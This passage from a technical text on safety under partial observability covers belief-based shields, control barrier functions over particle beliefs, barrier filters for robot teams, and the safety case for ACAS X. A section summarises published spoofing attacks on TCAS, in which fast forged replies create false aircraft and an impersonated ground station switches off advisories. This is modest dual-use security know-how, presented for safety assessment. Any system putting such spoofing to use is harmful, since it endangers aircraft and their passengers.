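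However, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 25.5% on TaxiNet is the best result from nine thresholds. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, the interval shield failed in 34% of runs, almost as often as the single-belief shield. In another TaxiNet experiment, which varied the width of the intervals, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, which left only 0.5% of runs stuck.

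A shield can also lower its failure rate just by stopping more runs. On Obstacle, 5.5% of all runs failed with the interval shield, compared with 16% with the single-belief shield. Among the runs that the shields did not stop, the failure rates were much closer, at about 28% and 34%.

A shield based on conformal prediction sets shows this even more clearly. It blocks any action that is unsafe in at least one state in the set. Scarbro and Mangal compared it with their own shields on simulated TaxiNet images, so the figures differ from those in the table. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of its 200 runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. Of the conformal shield's 29 runs that did not get stuck, 25 failed. At its most permissive setting, none of its runs got stuck, but 75% failed. The single-belief shield finished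 the most runs, 38%.

Even the interval shield fails in about a quarter of the main TaxiNet runs. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since a sensor reading often leaves several positions plausible and a shield cannot add information that the sensor did not provide.

The interval shield was too slow for the two larger problems, CartPole and Refuel. CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, has 82 states. Its observations nearly identify the state, so even the simplest shields finished at least 97% of runs, and the interval shield's extra computation would have helped little. Refuel, a grid with a limited fuel supply, has 344 states, and the support-based shield was also too large to compute for it. On Refuel, the single-belief shield had no failures at its safest setting but left 84% of runs stuck. A shield that used only the latest reading, at its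 most permissive setting, finished 97% of runs and failed in 3%.

Even on TaxiNet, a small problem, the interval shield takes 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for the single-belief shield. The interval shield can therefore make about a dozen decisions a second, which is too slow for a controller that has to react within a few milliseconds.

### When getting stuck is dangerous

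In the experiments, a stuck run ends. A real robot still has to do something, and stopping is not always safe. A drone cannot stop its rotors in mid-air, and a moving vehicle needs room to brake. In CartPole, the pole falls if the cart does nothing.

Suppose the shield allows every action until the robot is halfway across the warehouse crossing, then blocks them all. If other robots don't detect the stopped robot and enter the crossing with probability 0.05 per step, there is a 64% chance that one enters within 20 steps. Robots that do detect it will wait, and their own shields may then leave them stuck in the aisle.

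Runs get stuck when the states the robot might be in require different actions. If a plane is equally likely to be too far left or too far right, steering right is safe only in the first case and steering left only in the second. Each action has a score of 0.5, so a shield with β = 0.9 blocks both. The shield tests only the next action, not whether the robot will still have an admissible action afterwards. When a winning region exists, support-based shields have the advantage of including this check.

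A designer can provide a fallback action that is safe in every state where the robot might need it. "Stay back" works in front of the crossing, but once the robot is halfway across, stopping and driving on may both be unsafe. The shield should therefore let the robot enter only if it is likely to get out.

### Control barrier functions over beliefs

These shields choose from a short list of actions, but a robot's motors need continuous commands many times a second. A control barrier function suits motors better. The function h(x) is positive when the robot's position x is safe and negative when it is unsafe. For example, h can be the distance from the nearest wall. A safety filter changes the robot's command as little as possible while limiting how fast the robot may approach h = 0.

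If the robot doesn't know its position, it can't compute h(x). Vahs and colleagues represent its belief about its position with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of sampled positions called particles. Each particle moves according to the robot's commands and random noise. After a measurement, the filter copies the particles that fit the measurement well and drops those that don't.

Keeping every particle safe may be impossible, so the designer sets an acceptable risk δ for the time between two measurements. With N particles, the safety filter protects the safest p of them, where

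p = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For 1,000 particles and a risk of 5%, p is 951, and the filter may ignore the other 49. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to find a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all 951 particles and is as close as possible to the proposed command.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction. If the particles are independent samples from the true belief, the robot's real position can be treated as one more sample. With probability at least 95%, it is then as safe as the 951st-safest particle or safer.

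To limit the risk over the whole interval between measurements, the filter records the lowest value of h that each particle has reached since the last measurement, and ranks the particles by it. A particle that was unsafe for a moment therefore counts as unsafe for the entire interval. Without this record, the filter could ignore different particles at different moments. The risk at each moment would be at most 5%, but the chance of being unsafe at some point in the interval could be much higher.

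For a run with M intervals, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least (1 − δ)^M. This shrinks in the same way as Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee. With five measurements a second, a one-minute run has 300 intervals. For a 99% guarantee over that minute, the risk per interval must be

δ = 1 − 0.99^(1/300) ≈ 0.0000335

The conformal step then needs almost 30,000 particles. (The published formula for δ, which uses the total risk of 0.01 where this one has 0.99, looks like a misprint. It would guarantee a 1% chance of safety instead of 99%.)

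The proof also makes three assumptions that an engineer has to check. The optimisation problem must always have a solution, but it may not have one if some particles require the robot to go left and others require it to go right. The particles must be independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true for a finite number of them. The observation model must be correct, because the filter uses it to select which particles to keep.

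Vahs and colleagues also assume that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They saw no exception in their simulations or experiments, but a sensor that raises an alarm can do this. This is also a problem for offline barrier certificates.

Safety can also conflict with the need for information. In one simulated task, the robot gets its most accurate measurements right at the edge of the unsafe area. A separate controller steers the robot towards places where it can learn its position, but the safety filter may block that controller's commands until the robot is trapped. Vahs and colleagues detect this by checking whether the robot is still reducing its uncertainty. If it isn't, the controller tries a different command. This worked in a simulated test, but they have no proof that it always will.

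The hardware tests used a free-floating platform built for space-robotics research. Starting from an uncertain position, the platform had to locate itself by bumping into walls and reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. The filter computed commands in real time for beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers, which is good evidence that the method is fast enough for a real robot. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1% of runs would take far more testing, about 300 runs without a failure.

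### Barrier functions for teams

Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, apply the idea to a whole team that acts in steps. They define a function h of the team's joint belief that is zero or positive when the belief is safe. In its simplest form, their condition is

h(next belief) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current belief)

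where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, an action may use up at most half of the remaining safety margin.

In the earlier example, the robot drives across after two "clear" readings. Its belief in "occupied" rises as it drives, because another robot may enter. This belief must not exceed 0.2, so h is 0.2 minus the belief.

| Steps driven | Belief in "occupied" | Margin h | Lowest margin allowed |
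|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.188 | – |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.091 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

The filter allows the robot to drive the three steps it needs. If the crossing were longer, the filter would block a fourth step, even though the belief would still be just below the limit.

For a team, the filter first checks the joint action that the policy proposes. If that action fails, the filter checks every other joint action and picks the passing one whose immediate reward is closest to that of the original. Three robots with five actions each have only 125 joint actions, so the search is quick, but ten such robots would have almost ten million. The published algorithm gives no fallback for when no joint action passes.

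The algorithm also computes the next belief from an observation that the team won't receive until after it has acted. A sound filter would have to check every observation the action might produce, and could then block the action because of a single possible alarm.

At each step, every robot sends its observation to all the others, without errors or delays. Each robot then computes the same joint belief and joint action, and carries out its own part of the action. To do this, it needs the team's last joint action, the joint observation model and the joint policy. In effect, the team is a central POMDP with a copy of the planner on every robot.

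Ahmadi and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation with a drone, a small tracked robot and a larger wheeled one. The wheeled robot had to fetch a sample but had no external sensors, so its safety depended entirely on what the others observed. The designers required each of its moves to end on passable ground with probability at least 95%. Without the filter, the robot reached the sample but broke this rule on the way. The filter sent it on a longer route that satisfied the rule. A team that follows the rule may still be far from safe over a whole mission, because if each of 20 moves carried an independent 5% risk, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time.

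*Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) extends the filter to missions such as "always avoid the obstacles and eventually reach the sample". A second kind of barrier function must rise at a minimum rate, which sets a deadline. With the published settings, a team that starts with zero belief that it has reached the sample must raise that belief to 0.5 within 178 steps. In a similar simulation, the wheeled robot's own policy repeated one action, and the filter corrected it often enough for the robot to reach the sample. The collision rule multiplies the probabilities of two robots' positions, which treats errors in those positions as independent even if the robots share a faulty map.

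Both papers assume perfect communication, and a single lost message can undermine the guarantee. Suppose two robots arrive at a crossing from different sides, where either can safely go while the other waits. If robot 2 misses a message, the robots hold different beliefs and may choose different joint actions, each picking the one in which it goes and the other waits. Each robot's filter approves its choice because that joint action is safe, but both robots go and collide. To prevent this, a designer could make every robot wait until it has confirmed that the others chose the same joint action, though a poor radio link would then leave the whole team stuck.

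## Judging a safety case: the example of aircraft collision avoidance

Two aircraft on converging paths face much the same problem as two robots reaching a crossing from different sides. Each has noisy readings of the other's position, and a climb that is safe for one can be fatal if the other climbs too. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), bases its advice on a decision model with an uncertain state. Its developers and outside researchers have published much of the evidence about it, so it is a good example of what each kind of evidence can show.

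### A table of values for two aircraft

TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if they will soon pass too close, it looks for a climb or descent that would separate them, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) attribute the system's limited robustness to this fixed model, because radar recordings show that pilots often respond differently. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told it to descend. The crew descended and hit an aircraft whose pilot was descending on TCAS's advice. TCAS had no rule that would reverse the second pilot's instruction in time.

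ACAS X replaces the rules with an MDP. The state includes the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the last advice given. The actions are advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, reversing or strengthening an advisory carries a small one. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

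A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and finds the value Q(s, a) of every advisory a in every state s. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Regulators can certify the table and give every manufacturer the same one, and an update means loading new numbers without changing any code.

The advice depends on the model's assumptions. In a simplified version, pilots always need exactly five seconds to respond, so the best policy gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision. The full model assigns probabilities to many delays, which makes a late alert worthwhile.

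### What QMDP ignores

The table requires a known state, but an aircraft has only a belief. Once a second, ACAS X updates the belief from its latest measurements and averages the table's values over it:

Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a)

It then gives the advisory with the highest average. Kraske and colleagues name this method, QMDP, as the basis of ACAS Xu, the version for large drones.

QMDP accounts for uncertainty now but ignores it from the next step on, because Q(s, a) comes from a model in which the state is always visible. In the crossing example, a robot that could see the state would enter a clear crossing for 10 points and stay back from an occupied one for 0. Taking a reading first would therefore be worth 9 at a clear crossing and −1 at an occupied one. At a belief of 0.5, QMDP averages these to 4, so the robot takes a reading. This is the right choice, but the two-reading rule earns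 only 2.05. QMDP overestimates the value because it assumes that one reading will reveal the state.

Suppose the robot can also wait for a step with its detector off, at a penalty of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at 4.5 because it assumes that waiting will also reveal the state. The robot waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step, so it never crosses.

This problem affects aircraft less, because their sensors deliver new measurements every second whatever the system advises. But QMDP can still overvalue a delay. If an altimeter is biased, the next measurement will contain the same error, while the table's values are computed as if the error will be gone.

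The method also keeps the observation model out of the table. Kochenderfer and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the same logic can work with radar, satellite positions or cameras that meet set performance criteria. The drawback is that nobody has optimised the advice for the sensor an aircraft carries. A poor sensor affects the advice only by spreading out the belief. Kraske and colleagues describe ACAS Xu's observation function as approximate and argue that engineers must validate such a policy across a range of observation models before deployment.

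### Coordination between aircraft

Sensor errors can lead both aircraft to choose "climb". To prevent this, when an aircraft with TCAS gets an alert against another aircraft, it sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. If the two aircraft choose incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number must reverse its manoeuvre. An aircraft that receives contradictory instructions from two others may have to level off. The airliner version of ACAS X keeps this mechanism so it can work alongside TCAS.

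Each aircraft looks up advice for itself, and a fixed rule resolves clashes, which is much simpler than solving a Dec-POMDP. The same rule would work for two robots at a crossing, as long as their messages arrive.

### Testing by simulation and in flight

Flight testing alone cannot show that a collision avoidance system is safe enough. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at one per 100 million flight hours. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million flight hours without a collision.

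Developers therefore simulate encounters. As Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe, a statistical model generates the flight paths, models of the sensors and the logic determine whether an alert occurs, and the simulation records the outcome. The developers of ACAS X also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters, simulated particular procedures such as parallel landings, and stress-tested the logic on unlikely but difficult cases. They revised the logic after each of six rounds.

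In the 2012 results, ACAS X left 4.8% of the near-collision risk that aircraft would face with no such system, while TCAS left 9.0%. ACAS X also gave fewer alerts in two common situations where aircraft pass each other safely, but more in a third:

| Situation | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
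| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the last row to a gap in the model. They had not included parallel approaches when they optimised the table, because these approaches bring aircraft close together but carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake.

Later work simulated many more flight hours. *ACAS X*, a page from MGHPCC, the computing centre that hosted some of this work, mentions billions. More hours reduce the sampling error, but they don't correct a wrong sensor model, because every simulated hour uses the same model.

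The first flight test, planned for 2013, would put the new logic into existing TCAS hardware and keep the old surveillance. Test aircraft would fly prearranged encounters, some with planned blunders. This design isolates the effect of the new logic and shows whether the software runs in a real cockpit and whether pilots accept its advice. It provides little evidence about collision rates or about the new sensors that ACAS X is meant to support.

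RTCA, a US body that writes avionics standards, published DO-385 for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018 and DO-386 for the large-drone version in 2020. These standards set out what approved equipment must do, but they do not require airlines to replace TCAS. In July 2025, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) still described ACAS X as an upgrade that it was testing.

### Formal proof and its counterexamples

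Jeannin and colleagues instead proved which advice is safe. They assumed that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity, and that the pilot starts to comply within a given delay and accelerates at no less than a given rate. For a climb advisory, the lowest flight path that still complies is a parabola followed by a straight line. The advice is safe if the other aircraft always stays below or to the side of the danger zone around that path. They checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

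The researchers then compared these safe regions with an early version of the ACAS X table, known as run 13. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but another advisory would have met it. The first check required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. They found about 15 billion counterexamples among 196 billion states, or 8%.

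Many of these counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X tends to give mild advice at first and strengthen it later. A second check therefore tested only whether a later advisory could still prevent a collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, it found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples among 648 billion states, which is at most 0.14%. Some of those may also be harmless, since the proved condition is stricter than necessary.

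One counterexample from the first check is easy to follow by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and another, 600 feet above it, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They will pass each other in 20 seconds, and if neither changes course, the climbing aircraft will be about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the two pass about 30 feet apart vertically, well inside the danger zone. Developers had found the same behaviour in simulation and were correcting it in a later version.

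The check assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, which is an important limit for any argument about sensors. It also covers only the points stored in the table, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer continued this work in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022), using hybrid games, which combine the choices of several players with continuous motion.

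### False aircraft

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. It doesn't check who sent the reply. For years, the distance measurement still gave some protection, because an attacker on the ground had to reply extremely fast to seem close. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reported the first working attacks, tested on certified aircraft equipment in a laboratory. The radio used in the attacks could reply 28 microseconds sooner than a real transponder. A radio signal travels 4.2 kilometres and back in that time, so an attacker 4.2 kilometres away could make a false aircraft appear at distance zero and trigger an instruction to climb or descend.

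In another attack, the researchers impersonated a ground station and set the system's sensitivity to its lowest level, which switches such instructions off.

CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, released an advisory on TCAS II, the version in current use, on 21 January 2025. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* lists both problems, but only one has a remedy:

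| Attack | Remedy according to CISA |
|---|---|
| Switching off instructions to the pilot | Upgrade to ACAS X, or to a transponder that meets the newer DO-181F standard |
| Creating false aircraft | None at present |

ACAS X thus removes one weakness but leaves a less obvious one. Its belief can include an aircraft that does not exist, and a better decision table cannot correct that error. An observation model designed for noisy measurements gives a well-timed false reply the same weight as a genuine one. ACAS X can use other sensors, and a camera or radar could show that no aircraft is there, but only if the aircraft using ACAS X carries one and the software checks the reply against it.

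CISA considered exploitation outside a laboratory unlikely and knew of no case. Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, several aircraft approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received false instructions. Two senior members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that there were ten such instructions and three abandoned landings, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the instructions to the Secret Service's counter-drone equipment. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*, Senator Ted Cruz also blamed the Navy. The magazine *Flying* reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day.

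*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) argues that the events fit a deliberate attack. Eight aircraft broadcast alerts about an intruder at a steady 2,300 feet, while the pilots who commented saw nothing and the controllers knew of no traffic there. The recordings show what the aircraft received but not what the sender intended, so the claim of an attack remains unproven. If the cause was accidental, CISA was right that nobody had exploited the weakness, but the pilots still received false instructions. One source misled several aircraft in the same corridor, so their errors were not independent.

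### What to ask about a robot team

An assessor should start by finding out which observation model the safety case uses, and whether every part of the case uses it. In ACAS X, the aircraft's software contains one sensor model, the simulator needs its own, and the 2016 proof assumes perfect sensors. A warehouse team can have the opposite problem if its simulator draws detector errors from the same table that the robots use, because the simulation then cannot reveal that the table is wrong.

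The source of the data matters as much as the amount. TCAS had given an alert in all 100,000 recorded encounters. Replaying them can show which alerts the new logic avoids, but not which new alerts it would give where TCAS gave none. Other simulations were needed to find those. A warehouse that saves recordings only when the detector reports "occupied" would have a similar problem, since those recordings contain none of the dangerous misses.

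The safety case should also state the conditions in which the model is valid. Leaving parallel approaches, a familiar part of air traffic, out of the aircraft model produced thousands of extra alerts. For the crossing, the assessor needs a list of the lighting conditions, obstacle heights and shared causes of error that the data covers, and a description of what the robots do in any other conditions.

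The threat model has to include forged readings and messages, with defensible limits on them. The absence of known attacks does not justify a limit. After the Washington incident, it would also be sensible to include transmitters that interfere by accident, and to check whether one could reach the whole team.

Finally, someone has to keep checking the observation model in service, preferably without relying on collision counts. The FAA's monitoring programme collects TCAS alerts that aircraft transmit to the ground, and Longo and colleagues used similar broadcasts to narrow the source of the Washington signals to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres. At the crossing, a technician could test the detector 20 times a day with a dummy robot. A miss rate of 0.1 would give about 60 misses in a month. A rate of 0.141, the highest at which the two-reading rule meets the warehouse's 1% limit, would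 give about 85, and that difference is much larger than chance normally produces.

### What current rules require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, comes closest to addressing these questions. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's perception or design is inadequate, as when low sun hides an obstacle from a camera. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, look for unknown ones, show that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system in operation. However, the standard is for road vehicles, so developers of warehouse robots can only borrow its method, and it excludes cyberattacks.

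ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which in practice means robot arms, including those on mobile platforms. A driverless carrier without an arm falls under ISO 3691-4. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition, made the requirements for safety functions more explicit and added cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard relies on performance levels, which rate how rarely the parts of a safety function fail dangerously. A scanner can have an excellent rating and still miss a low trolley below its beam. Performance levels also cover faults that disable redundant channels within one machine, but an assessor cannot use them to determine how often two robots with the same perception network will make the same mistake.

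The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding law and will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, so a manufacturer will need some form of threat model. An outside body will have to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour, though a network that stops learning before delivery may not meet that description. The regulation does not prescribe an observation model or an amount of test data.

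For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year. If a manufacturer stores the sensor readings with those decisions, an investigator can compare the robots' actual error rates with those in the safety case.
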